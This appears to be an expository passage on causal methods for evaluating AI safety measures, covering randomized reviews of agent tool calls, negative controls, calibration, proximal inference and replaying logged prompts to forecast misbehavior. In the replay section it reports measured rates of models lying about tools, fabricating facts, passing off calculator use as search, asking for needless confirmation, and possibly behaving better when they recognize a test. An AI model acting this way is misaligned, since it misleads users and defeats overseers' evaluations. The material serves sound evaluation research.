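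A holdout is easier to justify if it is no larger than necessary, measures harm as well as engagement, and ends as soon as the answer is clear. Excluding teenagers and people in crisis from the holdout protects them, but then the company doesn't learn whether the safeguard works for them. Spillover is a problem here too. On Facebook, deleting one comment in a short thread prevented about 0.9 later violations by other participants. If a protected user and a held-out user were in the same thread, the safeguard would help both, so its measured effect would be too small.

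### Reviewing an AI agent's tool calls

Randomization can also happen within a single task. An AI agent makes a series of tool calls, such as looking up a customer's order and then cancelling it. Reviewing every call is expensive, so a company needs to know which reviews are worthwhile. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) flipped a coin at each proposed call to decide whether to run it directly or have another model, GPT-6 Luna, review it first. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer a question.

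Each run therefore contains several small experiments. Because the researchers set the probability of review themselves, the doubly robust estimate of one review's effect is unbiased even if the outcome model is wrong. For Kireyev's refusals, however, the probabilities had to be estimated.

The effect of one review can differ from the effect of a policy of reviewing. Suppose 20% of tasks contain an error that would ruin them, and reviewing either of two calls would catch it. The agent succeeds on 80% of tasks with no reviews and on 100% when the first call is reviewed, so a policy of always reviewing the first call adds 20 percentage points compared with never reviewing either call. But if a coin flip decides whether the second call is reviewed, the agent succeeds on 90% of tasks even without the first review, so the first review adds only 10 points.

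Policies are harder to evaluate than single reviews because few runs follow any given policy by chance. If an agent makes ten calls, only about one run in 1,024 will have no reviews. Sawarni and colleagues therefore modeled how the effect of a review depends on the tool, earlier errors and other features of the run, and used the model to estimate how each policy would have performed. The estimates are reliable only if the model is roughly right.

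They tested this on τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an online shop. For an agent built on GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls increased task success, whether the calls read data or changed it. The effects were clearly positive for cancelling orders and changing items, but not for changing payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that read data had almost no effect on average, although reviewing requests for account details helped.

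The researchers also ran nine policies directly with GPT-5 nano, 456 times each, and compared the results with predictions from 2,280 randomized runs. All nine policies improved success in both the direct runs and the predictions, and the direct result fell within the prediction's confidence interval for eight of them. This is encouraging, but wide intervals make such agreement more likely.

In ToolSandbox, where agents operate a simulated phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's tool calls for time and calculations raised its score by 1.8 points (−0.2 to 3.8). For one tool in that group, which builds timestamps from dates and times, the gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6), so the group average may have hidden a tool whose calls are worth reviewing. But the study examined 49 overlapping groups of calls, and even if reviews had no effect, we would expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero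 by chance. Sawarni and colleagues recommend testing such findings in a new trial with the comparison specified in advance.

The conditions also favored review, because a strong model was checking small ones. *The Intervention Paradox* (2026) gives a simple rule for when stepping in helps. Let p be the share of runs that would fail, r the share of those that an intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it disrupts. Intervening improves the success rate only if

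p > d / (r + d)

If reviews rescue 30% of failing runs and disrupt 10% of successful ones, they raise the overall success rate only when the agent fails more than 25% of the time. Review raises the success rate by six percentage points for an agent that fails 40% of the time, and lowers it by six for one that fails 10% of the time. In the paper's experiments, interventions reduced success by up to 26 points on tasks that agents usually completed, and raised it by 2.8 points on a benchmark where they usually failed.

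These results are about whether agents finish their tasks, not how much harm they cause. A review that stops an agent from deleting a customer's data may be worth having even if it makes the agent slower or less likely to finish its task. A company could always review irreversible actions and randomize reviews of the rest, but it would then learn nothing about how much harm the mandatory reviews prevent.

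## Can negative controls detect or remove hidden confounding?

Most safety interventions are assigned without a sharp cutoff or any randomization, so the users who get them may differ from other users in ways that the log doesn't record. Negative controls can reveal some of these differences. A negative control is either an outcome that the intervention can't affect or an exposure that can't affect the outcome being studied. If the usual analysis finds an effect for a negative control, the analysis is biased.

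Negative controls come from laboratory science, where researchers repeat an experiment without its key ingredient to see whether the result still appears. Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen popularized them in epidemiology in 2010. A negative control outcome is something the intervention can't affect, such as harassment when the intervention is a filter for self-harm content. A negative control exposure is something that can't affect the outcome except through the intervention, such as a filter that the company has assigned to an account but not yet switched on.

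A good control also shares the sources of bias in the real comparison, as Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative controls and how to use them*. If reviewers apply a filter to users who seem determined to misuse the chatbot, the number of spelling mistakes in their messages is a poor control. The filter doesn't affect spelling, but determination probably doesn't either, so finding no difference in spelling would not be evidence against confounding by determination.

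### Flu vaccination and deaths before the flu season

Observational studies once suggested that flu vaccination roughly halved deaths among older people. This was implausible, because flu was estimated to cause less than 10% of deaths in that age group, according to the review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*.

*Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (Jackson et al., 2006) tested for bias by looking at months when there was little flu for the vaccine to prevent. The study covered 72,527 people aged 65 and older over eight years. The table shows the risks for vaccinated people relative to unvaccinated people, with 95% confidence intervals.

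| Period | Death | Hospitalization for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before flu season | 0.39 (0.33 to 0.47) | 0.72 (0.59 to 0.89) |
| During flu season | 0.56 (0.52 to 0.61) | 0.82 (0.75 to 0.89) |
| After flu season | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.80) | 0.95 (0.85 to 1.07) |

Before the flu season began, vaccinated people's risk of death was already 61% lower than unvaccinated people's, so they must have been healthier. This bias was large enough to account for the vaccine's whole apparent benefit during the season. Adjusting for diagnoses in medical records didn't remove the bias, and made the vaccine look more protective in every period. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases*, a study of about 140,000 people in Manitoba, found the same pattern. Without the pre-season control period, researchers could have mistaken the larger adjusted estimates for stronger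 evidence that the vaccine worked.

The control periods exposed the bias but not the vaccine's true effect. If the bias during the season was the same as before it, the vaccine increased deaths by 44% (0.56/0.39 = 1.44). If it was the same as after the season, the vaccine reduced deaths by 24% (0.56/0.74 = 0.76). The bias also doesn't show that the vaccine is useless. *Enhanced Estimates of the Influenza Vaccination Effect in Preventing Mortality*, a later study in Navarra, Spain, linked vaccination to 16% fewer deaths. That is more believable than 50%, but it still exceeds the share of deaths that the review attributes to flu, so some bias may remain.

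### Four controls for deployment logs

Suppose a company puts a filter for self-harm content on some accounts. The simplest control is a harm category that the filter isn't supposed to affect, such as harassment. If the filtered accounts also have less harassment than the others, their users may be better behaved. But the control is invalid if the filter affects harassment too, for example by ending conversations that would have turned abusive. OpenAI's October 2025 update for people in distress may have had such a side effect, since failures on harassment prompts also fell by 15% in OpenAI's tests. Using harassment as a control could therefore have subtracted part of the update's own effect.

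A good control category shares the target category's confounders but is unaffected by the intervention, and categories that meet one requirement tend to fail the other. Conversations about eating disorders probably share many confounders with conversations about self-harm, but a self-harm filter is likely to affect both. The filter is unlikely to affect copyright violations, but those involve different users and motives. A company can at least run the filter on old conversations in the proposed control category to see how many it would block.

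Analysts can also compare the same accounts before the filter starts, as in the flu study. This control is invalid if users have already changed their behavior because the company announced the filter. Regression to the mean also makes it misleading if the company chose accounts just after an unusually bad week. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one is difference-in-differences. Sofer, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *On negative outcome control of unobserved confounding*, extend the same reasoning to other control outcomes.

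An analyst can also pretend that the filter launched on an earlier date. This is a placebo test, which *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes as a common tool in political science and economics. If the analyst tries 40 fake launch dates and ten of them show a fall in harm at least as large as the one at the real launch, the real fall isn't unusual. A fake date is invalid if the company made another change around then, or if the follow-up period runs past the real launch. Even valid fake dates can't detect a confounder that appeared only at the real launch, such as a news story about the filter, but a control category measured at that time might detect it.

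Sometimes a company assigns accounts to a filter before the filter is turned on. For example, the software might mark accounts for filtering on March 1, but a bug might keep the filter off until March 15. Any difference in harm between marked and unmarked accounts during those two weeks can't be an effect of the filter. This comparison isn't a valid negative control if marking an account had other consequences, such as an email to the user or closer attention from reviewers.

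Future exposure can also serve as a negative control. A presentation from the Sentinel Initiative, the US Food and Drug Administration's program for monitoring drug safety, gives the example of air pollution, since future pollution can't affect present health. Future filtering is a worse control, because companies often filter accounts in response to violations. Accounts filtered next week would therefore have more harm this week even without a hidden confounder.

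Tribbia tested a future exposure as a negative control on the simulated chatbot data, using the next version's quality scores in place of the current ones. The future scores strongly predicted current engagement (p < 0.001), but only because their correlation with the current scores was 0.97. The control therefore failed, but its failure was not evidence of confounding.

Tribbia also shuffled the quality exposures among users of the same version and, as expected, found no effect (p = 0.76). Shuffling also breaks the link between exposure and hidden traits, so an estimate due entirely to confounding would pass this test too. For a third check, Tribbia used the number of prompts as the outcome, which the simulation made independent of quality, and again found no effect (p = 0.29). With real data, it would be hard to argue that a better chatbot can't affect how many prompts people write.

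### Correcting an estimate with one control

Suppose that after a filter launches, harmful replies about self-harm fall from 1,000 a month to 600, or by 40%. In an untouched category they fall from 400 to 300, or by 25%. The number of conversations stays the same. If the hidden cause of the second fall reduced both categories by the same percentage, there would have been 750 harmful self-harm replies without the filter. The filter's own effect is then a 20% reduction:

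corrected ratio = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80

The correction makes the estimate less precise because the control has sampling error too. If the replies are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 34% to 46% before the correction and 4% to 33% after it.

This interval doesn't include the possibility that the hidden cause affected the two categories differently. For example, if the launch coincided with the end of exams, distress among students might have fallen more than harassment did. The table shows how the filter's effect depends on how much self-harm replies would have fallen without it:

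| Fall without the filter | Expected harmful replies | Actual harmful replies | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 600 | 33% reduction |
| 25% | 750 | 600 | 20% reduction |
| 40% | 600 | 600 | None |
| 50% | 500 | 600 | 20% increase |

All four rows fit the same data. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that analysts can't generally assume the bias has the same size, or even the same direction, in the control and the main outcome. They suggest it may be better to make weaker assumptions and accept a range of answers. If the analyst can defend only the claim that the hidden cause reduced self-harm replies by 10% to 40%, the filter's effect is between zero and a 33% reduction, before allowing for chance.

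The correction is also wrong if the filter affects the control category. Suppose the filter reduced harmful replies in that category by 10%, so that there would have been 333 without it rather than 300. The hidden cause then produced a 17% fall. If the hidden cause also reduced self-harm replies by 17%, the filter's true effect on them was a 28% reduction, and the corrected estimate of 20% is too low.

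### When a control shows no effect

Finding no effect on a negative control is reassuring only if the analysis could have detected one. Suppose the untouched category has about 40 harmful replies a month, and a hidden cause reduces the expected number to 30. A standard test at the 5% level would detect this 25% fall only about 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% fall, the category would need about 220 harmful replies a month. If the analyst observed 40 both before and after the launch, the 95% confidence interval for the change would run from a 35% fall to a 55% rise.

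Even with a large sample, a negative control can miss hidden confounding. A hidden trait might double the rate of self-harm replies while raising the rate of harassment by only 2%, so the bias could be negligible in the control but serious in the main comparison. Two biases could also cancel out in the control, for instance if users became calmer in the same month that the grader became stricter.

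Bots and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand what will count as a null result. For instance, a company could require the whole confidence interval for the change in the control to lie between a 5% fall and a 5% rise. Meeting that requirement would take about 3,200 harmful replies in each period, even if the observed rate didn't change. The paper also cites a review of 184 studies that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of them explained why the control should share the main comparison's bias.

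An apparent effect on a negative control can come from measurement error rather than confounding. For example, a new model's style might make the grader miss more harm in every category, in which case the labels need improving. Negative controls can also miss errors that pull estimates towards zero, such as random mislabeling. To catch these, Bots and colleagues suggest positive controls, which have a known effect that the analysis should detect.

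### Calibrating with many controls

Using many negative controls shows how much bias varies, which a single control can't show. Empirical calibration uses this variation to widen confidence intervals. *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2018) applied it to comparisons of depression treatments, using 52 negative control outcomes. One was ingrown nails, which no depression treatment is likely to cause. An analysis might still link them to a treatment that doctors prescribe mainly to older people, who get more ingrown nails.

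The analyst first runs the same analysis on every control. Since the true relative risk is 1, its logarithm should be zero, and any other result is error. After allowing for chance, the analyst estimates the average error, m, and its standard deviation, s. In the simplest version, the main estimate then changes as follows:

calibrated log ratio = observed log ratio − m

calibrated standard error = √(observed standard error² + s²)

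This version assumes that the bias doesn't depend on the size of the true effect. OHDSI's *Empirical calibration of confidence intervals*, a guide to the software for this method, includes this assumption as an option. Schuemie and colleagues relaxed it by creating artificial positive controls. They added simulated cases to the negative controls until the true hazard ratio was 1.5, 2 or 4, then checked how far the analysis's estimates were from these values.

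In the filter example, suppose the company has 20 untouched categories. Harm fell by 25% in a typical category, and by between 13% and 35% in about two thirds of them, which corresponds to s = 0.15. The calibrated estimate for self-harm is again a 20% reduction, but the confidence interval now runs from a 41% reduction to a 9% increase. With ten times as many conversations, it would still run from a 40% reduction to an 8% increase, because more data reduces chance error but not bias.

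Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, estimated from an automated analysis of the medical literature that at least 54% of findings with p < 0.05 would no longer be statistically significant after calibration. Calibration changes little when the controls show little bias. In the 2018 study, it changed the hazard ratio for stroke with the antidepressant duloxetine compared with sertraline from 1.13 (0.81 to 1.61) to 1.11 (0.77 to 1.62).

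A calibrated estimate can still be badly wrong. Five randomized trials had found that the antidepressant bupropion caused fewer sexual side effects than several alternatives. In one database, however, the calibrated hazard ratio for decreased libido was 1.43 for bupropion compared with sertraline (1.09 to 1.89), which is in the opposite direction. A likely explanation is that doctors gave bupropion to patients who already had sexual problems or worried about them. Negative controls like ingrown nails don't share that confounder. Similarly, if a router sends suicidal users to a safer model, the comparison of self-harm rates will have a bias that 20 negative controls such as spam and copyright wouldn't reflect.

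Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios*, measured how much the choice of controls matters. In their simulations with a hidden confounder, uncalibrated 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 31% of the time. Calibrating with five controls that the confounder affected to varying degrees raised this to 91%, but made the intervals five times as wide. Calibrating with five controls that the confounder didn't affect raised it to only 36%. Using 30 suitable controls instead of five added at most six percentage points. This is encouraging for a company with only a few good control categories, but it also means that a long list of poor ones won't help much.

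### Two proxies for a hidden confounder

Correcting an estimate with one negative control requires guessing how strongly the hidden confounder affects the main outcome compared with the control. Proximal causal inference uses a second control to estimate this relative strength. It treats both controls as proxies, or imperfect measurements, of the confounder.

Suppose reviewers put a filter for hacking requests on accounts that they distrust. The hidden confounder, U, is how determined a user is to misuse the chatbot. The outcome, Y, is harmful replies about hacking, and A = 1 if the account has the filter. The first proxy, W, is harmful replies about fraud, which the filter ignores. The second, Z, is whether the user signed up with a disposable email address. Reviewers may take the address into account, but it doesn't itself produce harmful replies. The log shows these averages per 1,000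 users:

| | Harmful fraud replies (W) | Harmful hacking replies (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, ordinary email | 10 | 20 |
| No filter, disposable email | 20 | 35 |
| Filter, ordinary email | 30 | 30 |
| Filter, disposable email | 40 | 45 |

Filtered users get 10 more harmful hacking replies than unfiltered users with the same type of email address, so the filter seems to increase them. Among unfiltered users, those with disposable addresses get 10 more harmful fraud replies and 15 more harmful hacking replies than the rest. The type of address doesn't cause either gap, so both must come from users' determination. This means that when greater determination adds 10 harmful fraud replies, it also adds 15 harmful hacking replies.

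Per 1,000 users, filtered users get 20 more fraud replies than unfiltered users with the same type of address. Without the filter, we would expect them to get 30 more hacking replies. They get only 10 more, so the filter prevents 20 hacking replies per 1,000 users. If we had assumed that determination affects both harms equally, we would have subtracted the fraud gap itself and estimated that the filter prevents only 10.

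The rule for converting W into Y is called a bridge function, h. It has to satisfy this equation:

E[Y | A, U] = E[h(A, W) | A, U]

In other words, among users with the same filter status and the same determination, h and the outcome have the same average. The analyst can't fit this equation, because U is hidden. But if determination explains every link between Z and the two harms, averaging over users with the same A and Z removes U:

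E[Y | A, Z] = E[h(A, W) | A, Z]

The log contains everything in this equation except h. After solving for h, the analyst computes the average effect as the mean of h(1, W) − h(0, W) over all users.

If the bridge function is linear, h(A, W) = b₀ + b₁A + b₂W, and the second equation becomes:

E[Y | A, Z] = b₀ + b₁A + b₂E[W | A, Z]

The analyst can solve this with two ordinary regressions. The first predicts W from A and Z. The second predicts Y from A and the predicted values of W, and its coefficient on A is the effect of the filter. In the table, b₂ is 1.5 and b₁ is −20. Adjusting for each user's actual fraud count instead would remove only part of the confounding, because the count is a noisy measure of the user's determination.

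The method also needs a completeness condition, which requires Z to be informative enough about W to determine the bridge function. Formally, within each filter group, if a function g(W) averages zero for every value of Z, then g(W) must be zero. In the linear version, Z only has to predict W among users with the same filter status. When the variables are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as the hidden confounder. If users can be curious, distressed or malicious, a yes-or-no variable such as whether they use a disposable address can't distinguish all three. The analyst can add more proxies, but each must meet the independence conditions.

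Good proxies are hard to find in logs. W must be unrelated to the filter once U is fixed, so an account's past violations are unsuitable as W if reviewers used them to decide who got the filter. Assignment to a filter that isn't running yet could serve as Z, as long as recent harm didn't determine the assignment.

Weak proxies make the estimate unstable. Suppose users with disposable addresses get only two more fraud replies and three more hacking replies per 1,000 users. The ratio is still 1.5, but chance errors of one reply in each gap could change it to 4 (4/1) or 0.67 (2/3). The filter would appear to prevent 70 harmful hacking replies per 1,000 users in the first case and three in the second. The analyst should therefore check how strongly Z predicts W within each filter group before relying on the method.

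Strong proxies can also bias the estimate. People with disposable addresses may have spare accounts. If they moved some of their hacking requests to those accounts, but not their fraud requests, the hacking gap in the table might be 5 instead of 15. The estimated ratio would fall to 0.5, and the filter would appear to prevent nothing. Penning de Vries and Groenwold found in simulations that when the proximal estimate's assumptions fail, it can be considerably more biased than a raw comparison that ignores confounding.

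## Can replaying logged prompts supply the missing comparison?

In replay, an AI company gives the same logged prompt to two models and reads both replies, whereas medical researchers can't give one patient both treatments at once. If the outcome is whether a reply breaks a safety rule, replay supplies the potential outcome missing from the log. Hidden differences between the models' users can't bias the comparison, because both models answer the same prompts.

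### Replaying models and running filters silently

Replaying logged prompts could help show how much of the drop in bad replies OpenAI's October 2025 update caused. OpenAI could give October's prompts to the August model and count the bad replies. The difference in bad replies between the two models would be the new model's own effect on those prompts, separate from the effects of rerouting and break reminders. OpenAI would need to have kept the old model, its settings and the prompts.

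A company can also replay each prompt several times, which helps when it has few usable logs. Suppose only 1% of prompts can lead to a harmful reply, and on those prompts the old model gives one 10% of the time and the new model 5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company needs about 44,000 prompts if each model replies once to each prompt, but only about 5,100 if each replies ten times.

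Running a filter in shadow mode allows a similar comparison. The filter checks live traffic and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. Suppose it flags 2,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers find harmful replies in 600 of those and in 400 of the rest. Switching the filter on would stop 60% of the harmful replies and wrongly interrupt 1,400 conversations. The real reduction would be smaller if blocked users rephrased their requests, but shadow mode can't measure this because nobody is blocked. It also leaves everyone without the filter's protection during the test, so it suits a new filter better than one already in use.

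### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest published test of replay comes from OpenAI. Williams and colleagues took conversations from one model's deployment, cut each off after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. They used automated graders to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the next model's release, they used the same graders to measure how often that model misbehaved in real use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four GPT-5-series models.

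The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, made by replaying conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
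| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. The median error across the releases studied was much smaller, a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

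Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that earlier models handled badly. Thirteen comparable rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the usual tests predicted seven. Three of the tests' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any test prompt, so the tests predicted no change. Excluding extremism, replay was right for nine of the ten changes and the tests for seven. For the 14 smaller changes, replay was right for eight and the tests for nine.

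For 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 categories, replay was closer than a forecast of no change, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. A forecast of no change is bound to do badly where rates change a lot, and a company can't know beforehand which categories those will be. Replay is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than for forecasting every category precisely.

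OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as preregistered, but according to the full paper, the team revised them after the release, using an improved method, before looking at the results. The original forecasts, registered before the release, didn't significantly beat either baseline, the hard prompts (p = 0.13) or the assumption of no change (p = 0.64). After seeing the results, the team corrected two errors that had made the baselines look worse than they were. In the final analysis, replay's advantage over the hard prompts has a p-value of 0.047, which the paper doesn't treat as confirmatory.

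Replay can also expose problems that nobody has thought to test for. An automated search of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. But this is only one example, and the behavior was fairly common and one the team already knew about. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

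### Why the forecasts were wrong

A replay forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because users send the new model different prompts. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment:

forecast / actual rate = (rate on own conversations / actual rate) × (rate on old conversations / rate on own conversations)

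The first ratio measures the environment error, and the second measures the prompt error. For example, suppose a behavior's actual rate is 10 per 100,000, but replay gives 5 on the new model's own conversations and 8 on the old model's. The simulated environment halves the rate and the old prompts raise it by 60%, so the forecast is only 20% too low even though both errors are large.

The environment caused most of the largest errors in the study. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed.

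An analyst estimating an intervention's effect can reduce this problem by replaying prompts through both the old and new models in the same simulation. If the simulation halves both models' harm rates, the ratio between them is still correct. Comparing the new model's replayed rate with the old model's actual rate would make the new model's harm rate look half as high as it is. The errors don't cancel if only one model depends on something the simulation gets wrong, such as a search tool.

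Replaying prompts is harder for AI agents, because they may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and websites. Those files and sites may have changed since the original conversation, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the tools' responses in tests on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When another model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access raised this to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might have noticed more. OpenAI has continued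 to use the method for agents, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behavior from internal coding traffic.

Realism also matters because models may behave better when they recognize a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests.

Replay is less accurate with older or less representative prompts. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Replay with WildChat picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviors most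 connected to agents as for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, so the data provide little evidence about long tasks with tools.

### Adding a small experiment

Replay shows what a model would have written, but not how the user would have reacted. Jin and Syrgkanis propose learning how users react from a small randomized experiment and combining that with replay. Their theorem uses five variables: X is the prompt and other recorded context, U is the user's hidden traits, A is the model, M is its reply, and Y is the outcome.

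Suppose many users send the same question about a medicine, and half of them are vulnerable. A detailed reply leads to harm for 8% of vulnerable users and 2% of the others. A cautious reply leads to harm for 4% of vulnerable users and none of the others. The first row below shows the averages from an experiment that assigns models at random, and the other two rows come from replay.

| | Detailed reply | Cautious reply |
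|---|---|---|
| Harm after this reply, from the experiment | 5% | 2% |
| Share of the old model's replies, from replay | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the new model's replies, from replay | 30% | 70% |

The old model's harm rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 2% = 4.4%, and the new model's is 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 2% = 2.9%. The new model therefore prevents 1.5 harms per 100 users.

Now suppose that in ordinary use the two models are equally popular, but 80% of the new model's users are vulnerable, compared with 20% of the old model's. The new model looks worse in the log, with a raw harm rate of 4.3% against 2.7% for the old one. Scoring each kind of reply from the log instead of the experiment would reduce this error but still understate the new model's benefit. It would appear to prevent only about 0.8 harms per 100 users, because vulnerable users disproportionately received the cautious replies.

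In general, let r(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment when the prompt is x and the reply is m. The theorem gives each model's value as:

value of model a for prompt x = average of r(x, M) over the replies M that model a gives to x in replay

Averaging over prompts then gives the model's overall value. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
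|---|---|---|
| Randomization | Chance alone decides which model each user gets in the experiment | Users switch accounts to get the other model |
| Valid replay | Replay gives the same mix of replies as real use, and the experiment includes replies of every kind that replay produces | Replay lacks the live search results |
| Consistent outcomes | The same user reacts to the same reply in the same way in the log, in the experiment and after launch | People behave more carefully because they know they are in a study |
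| No hidden influence on replies | For a given prompt and model, the user's hidden traits don't affect the reply | The model uses memories of earlier chats that the log omits |
| Matching prompts | The experiment's prompts represent the traffic of interest | The experiment excludes teenagers |

The model must also affect the outcome only through its reply. This assumption fails if, for instance, people are more likely to follow advice from a model with a famous name.

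The proof first shows that r(x, m) is free of confounding. Randomization makes the model independent of the user's hidden traits, and the fourth assumption makes the reply independent of them too, once the prompt and model are known. Among people in the experiment who sent the same prompt, those who received a particular reply are therefore a fair sample of all who sent that prompt. Because outcomes are consistent, their average reaction is the one the reply would cause after launch. Valid replay shows how often each model would give each reply, and matching prompts let the analyst average over the whole service. The proof does not use the ordinary log, so it holds however confounded that log is. The log only makes the estimates more precise.

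For models that took part in the experiment, comparing average outcomes between the randomized groups would identify their overall values without replay, although Jin and Syrgkanis say that identification requires both the experiment and replay. Replay lets the analyst use what they learned about one model's replies in the experiment to evaluate another model's. In principle, this could extend to a model outside the experiment, as long as its replies resembled ones that were in it. That would be very useful before a release, but the theorem covers only models in the experiment.

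Two real replies rarely match word for word, so the analyst has to predict outcomes from features of the text. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of doing this. One benchmark used 48 news articles and 20 summarization systems. The table shows how much worse each method's recommendations were than those of the best method, averaged over 48 settings.

| Method | How it uses the data | Excess loss |
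|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Pools the log and the experiment, with weights chosen by cross-validation | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Uses only the log | 7.9% |
| Grounded | Predicts from the log, then corrects with the experiment | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | Uses only the experiment | 8.8% |
| CVCI-Residual | Predicts from the log, then corrects with both sources | 24.0% |
| Representation-EXP | Uses the log to condense the text into fewer features, then learns from the experiment | 77.6% |

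The log helped most when the experiment was very small. With 20 randomized outcomes and 20,000 logged ones, CVCI's average loss was 0.0120, compared with 0.0140 for EXP-Only. With 200 randomized outcomes, EXP-Only did slightly better (0.0118 versus 0.0120). In a second benchmark, on fixing software bugs, Representation-EXP was among the best methods when the score mostly reflected qualities such as a fix's size, but it did worse than other methods when the score mostly reflected whether the fix worked.

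These results are weak evidence about safety. The researchers created the confounding by simulating which users chose which model, and it can't have been very damaging, because OBS-Only did well without using the experimental data. Neither benchmark measured harm, which is usually much rarer than a bad summary. If one conversation in 1,000 leads to harm, an experiment with 200 conversations has an 82% chance of containing no harm, in which case it can't be used to learn which replies cause it.

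### Replies to old prompts and total harm

A safer model can change what users write next, whether they come back and what they use it for. Replay at fixed prompts leaves all of this out. Let H(a, P) be the number of harmful replies when model a answers the set of prompts P. The total effect of replacing the old model has two parts:

total effect = [H(new, old prompts) − H(old, old prompts)] + [H(new, new prompts) − H(new, old prompts)]

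The new prompts are the ones people would send in the same period if they had the new model. Replay estimates the first part, the effect on replies when the prompts stay the same. The second part is the effect of people sending different prompts.

Suppose users send the old model 10,000 messages about suicide each week, and 5% of its replies are harmful. The new model gives harmful replies to only 2.5% of the same messages, so replay shows a fall from 500 harmful replies to 250. But people find the new model more sympathetic and send it 16,000 such messages a week, which produce 400 harmful replies at the same 2.5% rate. The effect at fixed prompts is a 50% reduction, but the total effect is only a 20% reduction. If the extra messages would otherwise have gone to a more dangerous chatbot, total harm across all services could have fallen further.

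Replaying later turns causes a related problem, because the logged conversation contains the old model's earlier replies. Suppose each user sends two messages. The old model's first reply is bad 40% of the time. Its second is bad 50% of the time after a bad first reply and 10% of the time after a good one, or 26% overall. The new model's first reply is bad 20% of the time, and its second is bad 30% of the time after a bad first reply and 5% of the time after a good one. If the new model writes only the second reply, following the old model's logged first reply, that second reply is bad 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15% of the time. In real use the rate would be 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, because fewer conversations would start with a bad reply. Replay therefore misses part of the benefit, and it would miss part of the harm if the new model's earlier replies made conversations worse.

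In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. This result is about forecasting the rates of bad replies in ordinary traffic, so it doesn't rule out harm that builds up over weeks. Their estimated prompt error includes some of the changes in what people write between releases, but it doesn't separate users' reactions to the new model from the effects of seasons, news and new features. To isolate users' reactions, a company needs to assign people to models at random and follow them, for example with a small holdout.

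Jin and Syrgkanis's method has the same limitation, because its fourth assumption generally fails in longer conversations.

### Can simulated users fill the gap?

A company could have a language model play the same user in a full conversation with each chatbot. Lin and colleagues argue that this is closer to an observational study than to a controlled experiment, because the simulated user can differ between chatbots. A short persona, such as "a 30-year-old man", leaves most of the person unspecified, and the simulator fills in the rest from the conversation. If one health coach discusses exercise in technical terms and another in general ones, the same persona may become a serious athlete with the first and a less active man with the second.

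Lin and colleagues call this user drift and express the bias as follows:

observed effect = true effect + bias from comparing different simulated people

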